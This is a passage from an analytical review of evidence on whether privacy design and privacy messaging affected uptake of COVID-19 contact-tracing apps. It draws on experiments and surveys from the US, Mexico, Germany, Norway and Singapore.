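The study recorded clicks but could not follow people past the download page, so it could not tell who installed the app. Someone may click because the advertisement worried them and they want to know more, or not click because a privacy line had already answered their question. Clicks are a fair proxy for installations only if people who click on each advertisement install the app at similar rates. A line that mainly attracts curious or suspicious people would look more successful than it was.

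The randomization was also flawed because Dooley and colleagues let Google's system determine who saw which advertisement. They ran 14 campaigns side by side with the same settings. Where Google had an estimate of the viewer's gender, women received 55% of the displays of common-good advertisements and 46% of the displays of self-interest advertisements. With about two million such displays of each type, this gap can't be chance, so the two sets of advertisements reached different audiences.

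The difference in gender alone had little effect on the results. Women clicked more often than men, but a shift of nine percentage points in the gender mix changes the average click rate by only about 2%, and the gap between the two appeals hardly moved when the researchers adjusted for age and gender. However, the audiences may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded, such as the websites they were visiting or how interested they already were in COVID-19, and those differences could produce an effect of 10% or 20%. The privacy results do shift with the audience. For "App data stays on your device" with the common-good appeal, the odds ratio was 1.20 over all displays but only 1.10 over those where Google had estimated the viewer's age and gender. The drop to 0.62 is harder to explain this way, because only a very different audience could produce it.

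The same person could also see several advertisements, or one advertisement many times, and the analysis counts every display as a separate case. This makes the results look more precise than they are.

### Mexico: a promise that lowered willingness

The clearest evidence of privacy messages backfiring comes from Mexico. In July 2020, Martínez and colleagues recruited 23,184 adults through Facebook advertisements and emails from a state government's ministries. They asked whether people would download a government app that helped them recognise COVID-19 symptoms, and then whether they would download it if it also traced contacts.

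A quarter of the respondents went straight to these questions. The others first read a short text and answered a yes-or-no question about it. One text was about how Facebook keeps people in touch with loved ones. Another described how the government had moved paperwork online, so that people could pay fines from anywhere. In the privacy text, respondents read that online platforms and apps "can have security issues" and that the government was working very hard to protect their data. The researchers then asked whether data protection was important to them.

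Among people shown no text, 93% said they would definitely or probably download the tracing app and 89% the symptom app. The privacy text lowered these shares by about 3 and 4 percentage points. The Facebook text made no difference, and the text about online paperwork raised willingness to download the symptom app by about 2 points but had no clear effect on the tracing app. The privacy text mainly reduced the share answering "definitely yes", which fell by about 7 points. More than half of that drop was offset by an increase in people answering "I think so".

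The privacy text contained a warning about security issues as well as a promise, so the warning might explain why it lowered willingness. Martínez and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people from another state and added a softer text, which said only that the privacy of Mexicans was a priority for the government. Both privacy texts lowered willingness by 4 to 6 points in this group, so the warning can't be the whole explanation.

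But even the softer text was a poor example of a privacy assurance. It didn't describe any protection or mention the app. It also ended with a question about whether people agreed that protecting their privacy was a government priority, which gave anyone who distrusted the government a chance to say so just before deciding about a government app. Martínez and colleagues thought that explaining how a particular app protects privacy might persuade people even if general promises don't.

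Everyone in the experiment received a small, specific privacy assurance, because the question about the tracing app described it as notifying people "without identifying personal information". The experiment therefore measures the effect of a government adding a general promise to a specific one.

Since 93% were already willing, the texts could lower the figure far more than they could raise it. The 93% is itself a reason for caution, because Mexicans showed little interest in the symptom app their government offered. People who say yes to a free hypothetical app may change their answer after a slight nudge that wouldn't affect their behavior.

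### Why some assurances reassure and others backfire

*Impact of Privacy Messaging on COVID-19 Exposure Notification App Downloads* (2023) reports an American experiment from November 2020. The researchers randomly assigned 860 smartphone owners from an online panel to read about an app either with or without a description of how it protects users' privacy. They analyzed 671 people after excluding those who didn't finish, failed a check that they had taken in the text, or already had such an app. Participants rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to install the app, keep it active and keep Bluetooth on.

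The average was 2.69 in both groups. The privacy text raised people's belief that the app would keep their data secure, from 2.58 to 2.74 on a similar scale, and three measures showed no sign that it made them worry more. The researchers concluded that health authorities need not fear that describing an app's protections will backfire.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the American data are compatible with any effect on intention between −0.13 and +0.15 points. In Mexico, about 7% of people moved down from the top answer, most of them by one step, which is a drop of roughly 0.1 points on a four-point scale. The American experiment could therefore have failed to detect a drop of that size, or an equally large benefit.

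For the reassurance hypothesis to hold, an assurance has to change what people believe about the app, and the new belief has to change what they do. In Ireland and the United States, assurances changed beliefs slightly. The American result matters most for the hypothesis because the study also measured intention to install, and the change in belief did not affect it.

Worry about privacy may often reflect a broader attitude that a privacy message can't change. In Ireland, people with high trust in the government were much less likely to bring up privacy, even allowing for age, education and anxiety about the pandemic. In *Contact-tracing app acceptance decisions are multifaceted and entangled*, von Schaik, Renaud and colleagues (2025) report a similar finding from surveys of an online panel in England in 2021 and 2024. Privacy assurances in an app's description did not influence whether people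 intended to use one in a future pandemic, but trust in the government and having installed the earlier national app did predict their intentions. Yet when people explained their decisions in their own words, they described privacy as an important consideration.

One set of experiments did find that assurances raised intentions to install a tracing app. In *Information Safety Assurances Increase Intentions to Use COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, 1,117 Australians rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to install an app, read about it, and rated it again, three days before the government released the real one. Ratings rose by about 0.9 points among people who read that the app would encrypt their data, that nobody could use the data for other purposes and that the system would destroy the data every 21 days. Ratings rose by about 0.4 points among people who read that the government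 would own the data, might keep them for a long time and might use them for other purposes. A repeat of the experiment with 888 Americans also found higher intentions with the safer terms.

One group of Australians read good privacy terms and the other read bad ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether mentioning privacy helps. The result fits the survey by Li, Cobb and colleagues, in which the only warning that reduced willingness to install was that authorities might use the data for other purposes. People seem to mind when a government says openly that it may reuse their data. Few governments would advertise that, so the half-point difference is probably larger than any gain a real campaign could get by announcing its protections.

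Both hypotheses can also be right, for different people. If 19% of the public already worry about privacy, as in the Irish survey, and a message persuades 10% of them to install the app, that adds 1.9 percentage points to uptake. If the same message also puts off 3% of the other 81%, that subtracts 2.4 points, and the campaign loses users overall. The 10% and 3% are invented, but when worriers are about a fifth of the population, a message gains users only if it persuades them at more than four times the rate at which it puts off everyone else. An assurance inside the app, or on a page for people who look for it, avoids most of this risk because, unlike the headline of a national campaign, it mainly reaches people who have already installed the app or are already asking about privacy.

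The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why some privacy messages reassured people and others backfired. Messages that described specific protections never lowered trust or belief in the app's security where researchers measured it, while general promises lowered willingness to adopt the app twice in Mexico. In Louisiana, however, a specific statement that data stayed on the device put people off when it followed an appeal to self-interest.

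### How little any message achieved

Sharif, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Nudges on Downloads of COVID-19 Exposure Notification Apps*, sent one email about Pennsylvania's app to each of 39,937 members of a health insurer. The emails varied at random in whether they described the benefits for the reader or for other people, and in whether they included the sentence "Over 650 000 Pennsylvanians have already downloaded the app!" None of these differences concerned privacy, but the trial shows roughly what a cheap message of any kind could do, which is a fair standard for judging privacy messages.

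Of the recipients, 42% opened the email and 4.6% (1,832 people) clicked the link to download the app. The most effective version described the benefits for others and left out the number of downloads. Of the people who received it, 7.4% clicked, about twice the 3.5% to 3.8% for the other three versions.

Adding the number of downloads to the best email halved its clicks. Sharif and colleagues suggest that readers may have felt less needed once they knew how many others had joined. Messages about subjects other than privacy can evidently backfire too, and intuition is a poor guide to which ones will.

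Readers who were already interested in the epidemic responded no better. In December 2020, Jordan, Yoeli and Rand added a short paragraph promoting tracing apps to a daily COVID-19 newsletter with 152,556 subscribers (*Don't get it or don't spread it*, 2021). About 40% opened the newsletter, and between 6.3% and 7.3% of those clicked, depending on whether the paragraph described benefits for the reader, for others or for both. Fewer than 3% of subscribers therefore clicked, whichever version they received. The small differences between versions may not come from the wording, because the publisher divided readers by surname and sent each version on a different day.

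Pennsylvania has about 13 million people, so 650,000 downloads amounted to about 5% of the population. An email that persuaded even 4% of its recipients to download the app would therefore have made a noticeable difference at almost no cost. But clicking takes less effort than installing the app, and some of the people who clicked may have already had it. By comparison, the best result for a line about privacy in Louisiana was about nine extra clicks per 10,000 displays.

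None of these trials recorded whether a message led anyone to install a real app. Researchers needed to see what was on people's phones to measure that. A German team could do so when it tested an information video.

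## Germany: an information video, a small payment and tracked phones

Germany launched the Corona-Warn-App on 16 June 2020, after its government dropped a plan for a central server in favor of a decentralized design. That summer, Munzert, Selb and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*, surveyed 2,044 members of an online panel. Of them, 649 had agreed to let software on their phones record which apps they used and when. These records went back to the launch, about six weeks before the survey began, so the researchers could see which of the 649 had actually opened the app.

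*Tracking a tracing app*, the team's account of the project, explains why it tracked phones. The app's privacy protections left researchers with download totals, which reveal nothing about the users, and survey respondents may claim to use an app because they think they should. A technical fault at first prevented the tracking software from recording anything from iPhones. The team could not recover the missing data and later ran an extra round of collection on all phones.

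### What the video changed

Of the 649 people whose phones were tracked, 41% had opened the app. Munzert and colleagues showed some respondents, chosen at random, a video about how the app worked, how it protected privacy and what benefits it had. The video improved their knowledge and opinion of the app, but did not measurably change the share whose phone records showed them using it. The American privacy text likewise changed beliefs but not intentions. The German result is stronger evidence because the researchers recorded behaviour rather than intentions.

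The trial is still weak evidence about privacy messages in particular. The video covered three subjects at once, so even an increase in uptake could have come from any of them. The trial also can't distinguish between two explanations for the lack of an increase. The simpler one is that none of the three subjects had much effect, but the privacy part might also have put some people off while the part about benefits persuaded others.

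The study could also have missed a small effect. If half of the 649 saw the video and 41% of each half would have used the app anyway, app use in the two halves would have to differ by nearly eight percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Counting only new users narrows that margin, but a gain of two or three points would probably still go undetected. Across Germany, such a gain would mean well over a million people.

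A more serious problem is that the participants had agreed to let a company log every app they opened. Such people are probably less worried about privacy than most, so a video about data protection could do less to reassure them. People who would never have joined such a panel might have found the video more reassuring, or it might have alarmed them.

Comparing the 41% with survey results gives a rough check on how unusual the tracked group was. Grill, Eitze and colleagues (2021) found in *Sociodemographic characteristics determine download and use of a Corona contact tracing app* that 36.5% of 4,960 online respondents reported between June and August 2020 that they had downloaded the app. For *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, Blom, Wenz and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of adults instead of relying on volunteers, and supplied internet access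 to those who had none. They estimated that in the week of the launch, 38% of people aged 18 to 77 were both able and willing to install the app. The tracked group was therefore only somewhat keener than average. If survey respondents overstate their use, the real gap is larger.

### A few euros

Munzert and colleagues then offered €1, €2 or €5 for installing the app to people who did not have it, some of whom had watched the video. The payments raised tracked uptake by 17 percentage points.

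A payment of €5 or less was enough to overcome whatever had kept those people from installing the app. That could have been a mild worry about data, but it could as easily have been laziness or indifference. The experiment doesn't show why other people turned the offer down, and they may include everyone with a serious objection to surveillance. The selection problem also applies here, because people who already share their phone data with a research company are likely to accept money for installing one more app.

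The Hertie School, where Munzert worked, said when it announced the results that the app's focus on privacy had led to wider acceptance in Germany. The study provides no evidence for or against this claim, because everyone in it was offered the same decentralized app.

In *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), Fast and Schnurr tested payments on people who hadn't volunteered for tracking. They invited students at the University of Passau to an online experiment in July 2020 without mentioning the app, so that people with strong views on it would not stay away. Of 367 participants, 173 had a suitable phone and had not yet installed the app. Some were offered nothing, some €10 for installing it on the spot, and some €10 for installing it and leaving contact recording on for at least 12 of the next 14 days. A fourth group could choose between keeping the €10 and giving it to charity.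 Participants proved what they had done by holding the phone up to a webcam or sending an authenticated screenshot. The researchers checked whether the app was still recording contacts after two weeks and again after eight months.

The table shows the share of each group at each stage. The installation figures are approximations calculated from the differences and drop-out rates that Fast and Schnurr report.

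| Offer | Installed the app | Recording contacts after 14 days | Recording contacts after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (52 people) | 29% | 19% | 17% |
| €10 for installing (35 people) | 94% | 40% | 20% |
| €10 after two weeks of use (38 people) | 74% | 58% | 29% |

The immediate €10 payment got nearly everyone to install the app, but almost four in five of those installers had stopped using it eight months later, compared with two in five unpaid installers. Fast and Schnurr conclude that one-time payments don't produce lasting use, because they attract people who care less about the app's purpose. Unpaid installers did score higher on a measure of altruism.

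This is convincing for the payment on installation, but less so for the delayed payment, because 29% against 17% is a sizeable gap that the experiment was too small to confirm. With groups of 38 and 52, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 30 percentage points. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the immediate payment cost more than €300 for each additional person still using the app after eight months, and the delayed one about €50.

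The participants who stopped mostly gave practical reasons. Twenty-four mentioned having to keep Bluetooth on all the time, and 20 saw little or no benefit in the app. Bonsall and Kendall had expected people to delete an app that warned them too often, and there is slight evidence of this in *Corona-Warn-App*, a factsheet of survey results from the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Frequent risk messages in the early period seem to have led more of the very mobile users to delete the app.

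Fast and Schnurr also asked a separate group of students whether they would install the app, without having them do so. Among those who didn't already have it, about two-thirds said yes, 2.3 times the 29% who actually installed it in the unpaid group. Because both groups came from the same pool and followed the same procedure up to the point of installing, this is the cleanest measure of how far the choice experiments on tracing apps may have overstated uptake. The ratio comes from students in one town, though, and may not hold for other people.

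### Privacy concern among people who could have installed it

Fast and Schnurr found that concern about privacy on the internet in general had no detectable effect on whether people installed the app or kept using it. But the more sensitive people considered the data the app collected, the less likely they were to install it. The chance of installing fell by about six percentage points for each step up the sensitivity scale, and the effect was still there after eight months. This fits Solove's distinction between general attitudes to privacy and decisions about one particular risk.

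The researchers also suggest that general concern made no difference because the app's decentralized design may have satisfied people who would otherwise have refused. This is the closest any of the German experiments comes to supporting the 2020 claim, but testing the suggestion would require a comparison with a centralized app, which the students weren't offered.

Surveys with more ordinary samples do find that privacy matters. In *Investigating factors that affect the adoption of COVID-19 contact-tracing apps*, a representative survey of 952 Germans, people with more privacy concerns were less likely to use the app, while those who saw more benefits in it or knew more about it were more likely to. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) ran four surveys between March and November 2020 for *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*.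 Trust in the app's security and belief in its effectiveness were the strongest predictors of having downloaded it. Among people who had not downloaded it, belief in its effectiveness best predicted whether they intended to.

Munzert and colleagues found higher uptake among people who trusted the national government, the health system and science. In the surveys by Kozyreva and colleagues, people who trusted science and the government's guidelines also trusted the app's security more and believed more strongly that it worked. So people's existing trust in the authorities behind the app may affect uptake partly by shaping how safe they think it is, and a change of architecture would do little to alter that trust.

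The direction of causation is uncertain in all these surveys. Grill and colleagues found that 83% of people who had downloaded the app trusted it to comply with data protection law, compared with 32% of those who had not. Trust may have led people to install it, but people also have a motive to think well of an app they have installed and badly of one they didn't bother to install. Other gaps in uptake had no obvious connection to privacy. The odds of having the app were 2.3 times as high in western Germany and Berlin as in the eastern states, and households with higher incomes were much more likely to have it.

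The first two surveys by Kozyreva and colleagues, conducted before the real app existed, described imaginary tracking schemes. About 55% of respondents found a harsh, nearly oppressive scheme acceptable, compared with 61% to 64% for a mild one and 59% for a Bluetooth app from Apple and Google. Respondents accepted the harsh scheme nearly as often even though they recognised that it was a much greater threat to their privacy. However, calling a scheme acceptable takes less effort than installing an app, and March and April 2020 were frightening months. Support for giving the government access to medical records fell from 68% to 35% by November. People might have rejected in the second wave a design they had tolerated in the first. This is a reasonable argument for privacy protection, but none of the app surveys tested it.

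### Reasons for staying away

In March and April 2021, Munzert and the polling company respondi asked 2,099 smartphone users about tracing apps, and slightly more than a third had installed the Corona-Warn-App. According to the Hertie School, 57% of non-users doubted that it was effective, a quarter cited government surveillance, a quarter cited data privacy, and 24% cited the need to keep Bluetooth on. People could give several reasons, so the share who cited surveillance, data privacy or both was between 25% and 50% of non-users, or very roughly between a sixth and a third of all smartphone users.

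Privacy ranked higher in *Who does or does not use the 'Corona-Warn-App' and why?* (2021), a survey of 1,972 adults in which non-users most often named privacy concerns, doubts about effectiveness and a lack of suitable equipment. Privacy and ineffectiveness were also the two leading reasons when Kozyreva and colleagues gave people a list, but trouble with smartphones became much more prominent when people answered in their own words. As in Redmiles's American survey, how the question was asked affected the answer. Grill and colleagues suspect that data protection is an easy excuse, as the Irish answers also suggested.

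Even so, many Germans cited privacy as a reason to refuse an app whose design largely followed what privacy experts wanted. One explanation is that they didn't know this. *Never ever or no matter what* (Häring, Gerlitz and colleagues, 2021) says the public debate before the launch centred on centralized and decentralized storage. Yet in the late summer of 2020, Kozyreva and colleagues found that only 35% of non-users knew that the app worked by Bluetooth, and by November this had fallen to 26%. Among users, the figures were 76% and 65%. Someone who doesn't know that the app uses Bluetooth is unlikely to know where it stores its record of contacts.

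Researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt surveyed more than 1,000 people and found that 55% were willing in principle to install the app, but downloads at the time equalled only 23% of potential users. According to PTA IN LOVE's *Corona-Warn-App*, lack of knowledge was one of the main reasons for the gap, and people feared that the app would trace them by GPS or pass on their data, which its design was meant to prevent. The app did not record location.

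The Frankfurt researchers called for more information. The video, which tested whether better information would persuade people to use the app, corrected some of their ignorance but did not measurably increase use. Perhaps people who already oppose an app don't bother to learn how it works, in which case their ignorance results from their refusal.

Germany never released an app with a central server, so none of the German studies could measure how many more people would have refused one. Norway released a centralized app and later replaced it with a decentralized one.

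## Norway: a centralized app replaced by a decentralized one

Norway launched its first tracing app, Smittestopp ("infection stop"), on 16 April 2020, about a month into its lockdown. Two months later, the country's data protection regulator stopped it because it collected so much data. In December the government launched a decentralized app under the same name. This is a rough natural experiment, because the same population was offered a centralized app and then a decentralized one, but much more than the design changed between April and December.

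### An app that uploaded everyone's movements

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health developed the first app with Simula, a state-funded research laboratory. The app uploaded every user's GPS positions and Bluetooth contacts every 20 minutes to a central store, which kept them for 30 days, according to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), a study of both apps. In the usual centralized design, only infected users send their contacts to the server. The institute wanted to use the data both to warn contacts and to measure how people's movements changed under the restrictions, and users could not agree to the first use without the second.

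Politicians, journalists and programmers criticised the app before it came out. Science Norway reported that one in four of the 1,789 people in a pre-launch survey said they would not download it. Many were concerned that the authorities could misuse the data, and others didn't think the app would have any effect.

Prime Minister Erna Solberg told Norwegians that as many people as possible had to download the app "if we want to get our lives back" (Brown 2021, *Democracy and the politicization of personal health data*). She also said that it would let the government lift restrictions earlier. *Norway's Smittestopp ('Infection Stop') App as a Socio-Legal Problem*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports 1.5 million downloads by the end of April, in a country of 5.4 million, and 899,142 active users on 28 April. The app had been available for two weeks and was the most intrusive tracing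 app in northern Europe.

The app then lost about a third of its active users in five weeks. The number fell to 750,000 by mid-May, according to Privacy International's *Experts find privacy and security issues in Norwegian contact tracing app*, and to almost 600,000 by 3 June.

Privacy may explain part of this, because criticism grew in May. More than 300 technology professionals signed a petition for a different approach, and a government-appointed expert group concluded that the app handled neither security nor privacy responsibly. But users had other reasons to leave. The first version used so much battery that it became a "standing joke", according to Science Norway's *Norway’s coronavirus tracing app halted by Data Protection Authority*. Most users also could not receive warnings, because the institute was testing them in only three municipalities while it collected data from the whole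 country. By mid-May the app had not found any infected people. Infections were also falling, so users had less need for warnings.

### Why the regulator stopped it

On 12 June, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority notified the institute that it intended to temporarily ban the app from processing personal data. The legal test was proportionality, meaning the public benefit must be large enough to justify the intrusion. The authority explained its reasoning in a press release, which the European Data Protection Board republished as *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020).

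Some of the objections concerned the app's design. Other European countries traced contacts with Bluetooth alone, and the institute had not shown why it needed location data. Users could not agree to tracing without also agreeing to research. The institute had promised to analyse only anonymous data but had not yet built a system to anonymise it, although the app had collected nine billion GPS positions in three weeks.

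The other objections were about the app's benefit. Infections were so rare that the institute could not check whether the app warned the right people, and only about 14% of people aged 16 and over were using it. In the 2020 debate, experts had predicted that an intrusive app would attract too few users. In Norway, low use also made the intrusion harder to justify legally.

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, said Norway would be less able to prevent new outbreaks while it had no vaccine or effective treatment, according to the institute's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020). The institute nevertheless stopped collecting data on 16 June and deleted what it had. It asked people to keep the app on their phones in case the institute could restart it.

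That same day, Amnesty International published an analysis of 11 apps from Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and ranked Smittestopp among the most alarming for privacy, alongside Bahrain's and Kuwait's apps. Its main objection, according to Amnesty International's *Norway*, was that the app tracked users' locations live or nearly live. Amnesty had sent its findings to the Norwegian authorities two weeks earlier, but the public saw them only after the institute had announced the shutdown, so they can't be why people had stopped using the app by early June.

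Parliament voted on 16 June that users must be able to consent to tracing and research separately. In September the Norwegian Institute of Public Health gave up on the first app and chose Apple and Google's Exposure Notification system, partly because the EU recommended that approach and other countries were adopting it, according to the institute's *NIPH starts work on a new solution for digital contact tracing*.

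Norway had no working app for six months, including the start of the autumn wave. A regulator can leave an intrusive app with no users even if millions of people are willing to use it. Neither choice experiments nor trials of privacy messages can detect this effect of design on uptake.

### The two apps side by side

The second Smittestopp came out on 21 December 2020. It reused code from the Danish app, recorded only Bluetooth contacts and kept them on the phone. The institute published the code and invited outside experts to help develop the app. Eivind Arvesen, who had written about the first app's flaws on his blog, said in his talk *If at first you don’t succeed* (2021) that some of that app's most vocal critics now vouched for the second.

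The percentages below are shares of the whole population of 5.4 million.

| Date | App | Time since launch | Downloads | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 2020 | First | 2 weeks | 1.5 million (28%) | 899,142 (17%) |
| 3 June 2020 | First | 7 weeks | 1.6 million (30%) | Almost 600,000 (11%) |
| 1 February 2021 | Second | 6 weeks | 691,400 (13%) | Unknown |
| 12 September 2021 | Second | 9 months | Just over 1 million (18.5%) | Unknown |
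| Mid-January 2022 | Second | 13 months | About 1.1 million (20%) | About 1 million (19%), very uncertain |
| February 2022 | Second | 14 months | 1.3 million (24%) | Unknown |

Six weeks after its launch, the more private app had less than half as many downloads as the first app had after two weeks.

The comparison is different for active use. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health could not see who was using the second app, so its *Nøkkeltall fra Smittestopp* ("key figures from Smittestopp") estimates the number of active users from server traffic. Each phone fetched the codes of infected users about six times a day. In mid-January 2022, the servers recorded six to eight million fetches a day, which implies between 1 million and 1.3 million phones. The top of that range is higher than the number of downloads, so the estimate can't be very accurate. But if it is roughly right, the second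 app eventually had about as many active users as the first at its peak, and many more than the first had in June 2020.

Seven weeks after its launch, the first app had almost 600,000 active users. Six weeks after its launch, the second had 691,400 downloads. It would have had about as many active users as the first if nearly nine in ten of the people who downloaded it were still using it. That is a high share, but the 2022 estimate implies a similar one.

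People may have kept the second app for reasons other than privacy. The first app drained their batteries, whereas the Exposure Notification system runs in the background and gives people little reason to delete it. The second app's users had also installed it under less official pressure, so they were probably more committed. Similarly, German students who installed their country's app without being paid were more likely to keep it than those who had received €10 on the spot.

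Few of these users reported their infections. By October 2021, 5,664 people had used the second app to notify others, about 3% of registered cases, compared with more than a third in England and Wales for most of the time their app was in use. Reporting required an electronic identity check and a positive test in the national health register, and children under 16 could not use the app. The app therefore contributed less to tracing than one would expect from a million installations.

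### What else changed between April and December

The first app launched when people were frightened and living under restrictions, and the prime minister presented it as a way out of them. The second launched less than a week before Norway's first vaccinations, so people could already expect another way out.

The government also promoted the second app more gently, partly because of privacy law. The legal basis for the first app was a regulation, while the second relied on each user's consent, which is valid only if freely given. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* points out that repeating the message that people should download the app to get their freedom back would have undermined that consent. The more careful legal design may therefore explain some of the difference in downloads, even if nobody disliked the app itself.

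The download figures partly show how much official appeals mattered. On 3 January 2021, a minister mentioned the second app at a press conference, and people downloaded it 85,000 times in the next 12 hours, according to *Svar på covid-19-oppdrag fra HOD 284b*, a report to the ministry by the Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet). That was about an eighth of all downloads in the app's first six weeks. Another minister's mention three days later brought 27,000 downloads in 18 hours. New restrictions may also have contributed to the first jump. The government decided on them the same day, as Helsedirektoratet (2021) noted in an earlier reply. Between February and September, when there was less publicity, the average was only about 10,000 downloads a week.

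The authorities considered texting everyone over 16 in January 2021 but feared that some people would find a message from the state invasive, so they first tried it on 360,000 people in one county. In early 2022 they texted the whole country and advertised on social media. Smittestopp became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, and total downloads rose from about 1.1 million in mid-January to 1.3 million by 10 February, according to Helsedirektoratet's *Svar til HOD på oppdrag 62*. The app's design hadn't changed, but the Omicron variant was spreading fast, which probably made people more receptive. Most adults had been vaccinated by then, so vaccines had not removed all interest in the app.

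Norway's second app took much of its code from Denmark's, which had reached 38% of Danes by the time Norway's had reached 18.5% of Norwegians. This hints that something other than the design held the Norwegian app back. Denmark had launched its app six months earlier and had no failed predecessor.

### What Norwegians said about both apps

Brown compares polls from 2020 in which 60% of respondents were interested in the first app and 40% in the second. Trust in the government hardly changed, from 74% just before the first app's release to 72% just after its withdrawal. Something specific to the app therefore put people off, rather than a general loss of trust in the authorities.

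Brown's explanation is that politicians had asked people to download the first app because Norwegians trust their government, so its failure made people more sceptical of the second. This is plausible and consistent with the figures. Interest fell by a third, and downloads fell by about as much, from 1.6 million for the first app to just over a million for the second by September 2021. If the two drops are related, most of the missing users were lost before the second app was released. But people may have lost interest because the first app drained their batteries or never warned anyone, rather than because they feared surveillance.

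A survey from the week of the second launch separates the effect of privacy from other causes a little better. About a third of respondents said they would use the app, 36% said they would not and 29% didn't know. These shares had barely changed in two weeks, although 9% fewer people were worried about privacy than before. Many said they needed more information, and many thought the app would not work.

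Willingness to install the app did not rise within two weeks as fear of surveillance receded, which suggests that this fear was not the main obstacle. This matches the American experiment in which a privacy text improved people's beliefs about an app but not their intention to install it. However, two weeks is a short time, and the people who stopped worrying may have already planned to install the app.

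More people also refused the private app (36% in December) than the intrusive one (one in four before its launch). The surveys may have worded the question differently, and by December people had lived through nine more months of the epidemic. Still, some people in both surveys doubted that an app would do any good, and a decentralized design does little to address that doubt. It can even make the doubt harder to dispel, because the second app's privacy protections left the institute with very little information about whether the app worked.

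The claim made in 2020 was that a private app would attract more users than an intrusive one launched under the same conditions. To test this in Norway, the government would have had to launch the second app in April, with the prime minister's appeal behind it and no earlier failure. Such an app might have passed 1.5 million downloads, since it might have won over some of the one in four people who refused the first. Norway's experience does rule out the stronger claim that people won't install an intrusive app in large numbers. Norwegians did so within two weeks, after a public argument about the app's privacy, though most of them trusted the government that asked them to.

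## Singapore: uptake after a privacy promise was broken

Singapore kept broadly the same app throughout the epidemic, but it broke a promise about how the app's data would be used. The government launched TraceTogether on 20 March 2020 and said it would use the data only to trace contacts. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, it admitted that the police could also obtain the data. Official figures show how many people then left.

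### Records that only the government could read

Suppose Anna and Ben, the strangers on the bus, live in Singapore and use TraceTogether. It works much like other centralized apps, except that the Ministry of Health also stores their phone numbers. When Anna tests positive, the ministry sends her a PIN, which she must enter before her phone uploads anything, according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2021). The ministry then decrypts Ben's code and looks up his number, as *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* describes, and contact tracers decide what to do about him.

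The ministry worked out who had met whom, but the records stayed on users' devices unless the ministry needed them for tracing. The devices deleted the records after 25 days, and the app did not record GPS positions.

The government can read the codes on Ben's phone, although he cannot, so if the police could demand the phone, they could learn whom he had been near in the past 25 days. The same demand would reveal much less under the Exposure Notification system, because no authority keeps a register linking its codes to names. In Singapore, only law and policy could prevent other uses of the data.

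That protection was a government promise. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's digital programs, told parliament on 5 June 2020 that the data were "only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). The app's privacy statement gave the same assurance, as opposition MP Gerald Giam later pointed out in *TraceTogether and police investigations* (Giam 2021).

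### How uptake passed 70%

By that June speech, people had downloaded the app 1.5 million times, equal to a little over a quarter of the population. Norway's first app had reached 28% by the end of April, so Singapore's uptake was not unusual while the app was voluntary and the promise intact. Balakrishnan said the government would not make the app compulsory for the time being because it worked poorly on iPhones, which suspended its Bluetooth scanning in the background. Instead, the government developed a token, a small device that did the same job without a smartphone. It gave tokens first to older people without smartphones and, from 14 September, to the wider public.

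Singaporeans already had to check in at many public places through SafeEntry, usually by scanning a QR code or showing an identity card. On 20 October 2020, the government announced that by the end of the year workplaces, schools, shopping malls and restaurants would accept only the TraceTogether app or token for check-ins, according to the digital ministry's online notice *Enable Further Safer Reopening With SafeEntry And TraceTogether Programme* (MDDI, 2020). An MP asked why, given earlier assurances that the program would not be compulsory. The health ministry replied that it had not made TraceTogether mandatory at all times, and that higher participation would allow the country to reopen safely (MOH's *TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2020). The government also made uptake of about 70% a condition for the next stage of reopening.

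Uptake passed 70% in December. For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (2022), Huang, Tay and colleagues interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. The share using TraceTogether rose quickly after the October announcement, while comments about it became more negative. The researchers inferred that many people had started using it involuntarily.

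Besides making the announcement, the government was handing out tokens at more and more community centres, which also raised uptake. Tokens mattered most to older women, two-thirds of whom preferred them to the app, and whose uptake had been the lowest of any group in July. The opposition leader Pritam Singh recalled that uptake was still around 50% in early December and reached 70% on 21 December (Singh 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*). If he is right, the steepest rise came weeks after the announcement, when the deadline was close and tokens were easier to get.

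The government then postponed the requirement to 2021 so that everyone who wanted a token could collect one first (gov.sg, 2020). Cinemas, large religious services and some other venues already insisted on TraceTogether, but the general rule took effect only on 17 May 2021 (MDDI, *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry Brought Forward To 17 May 2021*, 2021). By then, about 92% of people over six had enrolled. The requirement therefore increased enrolment mostly because people thought they would soon need TraceTogether to enter a mall or an office. France later gave its app a comparable practical use, the health pass.

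Migrant workers had to take part in TraceTogether from May 2020, according to *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

### The disclosure and the law that followed

On 4 January 2021, an MP asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed the police to obtain any data, including TraceTogether data (Tan 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). According to Giam, the government changed the app's privacy statement only that afternoon.

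Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he "had not thought of" the code when he made his promise (Balakrishnan 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). He argued that the code treated TraceTogether no differently from phone or bank records, which the police could also demand. Shanmugam wrote that the police had asked for the data once, for a murder in May 2020 (*Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*).

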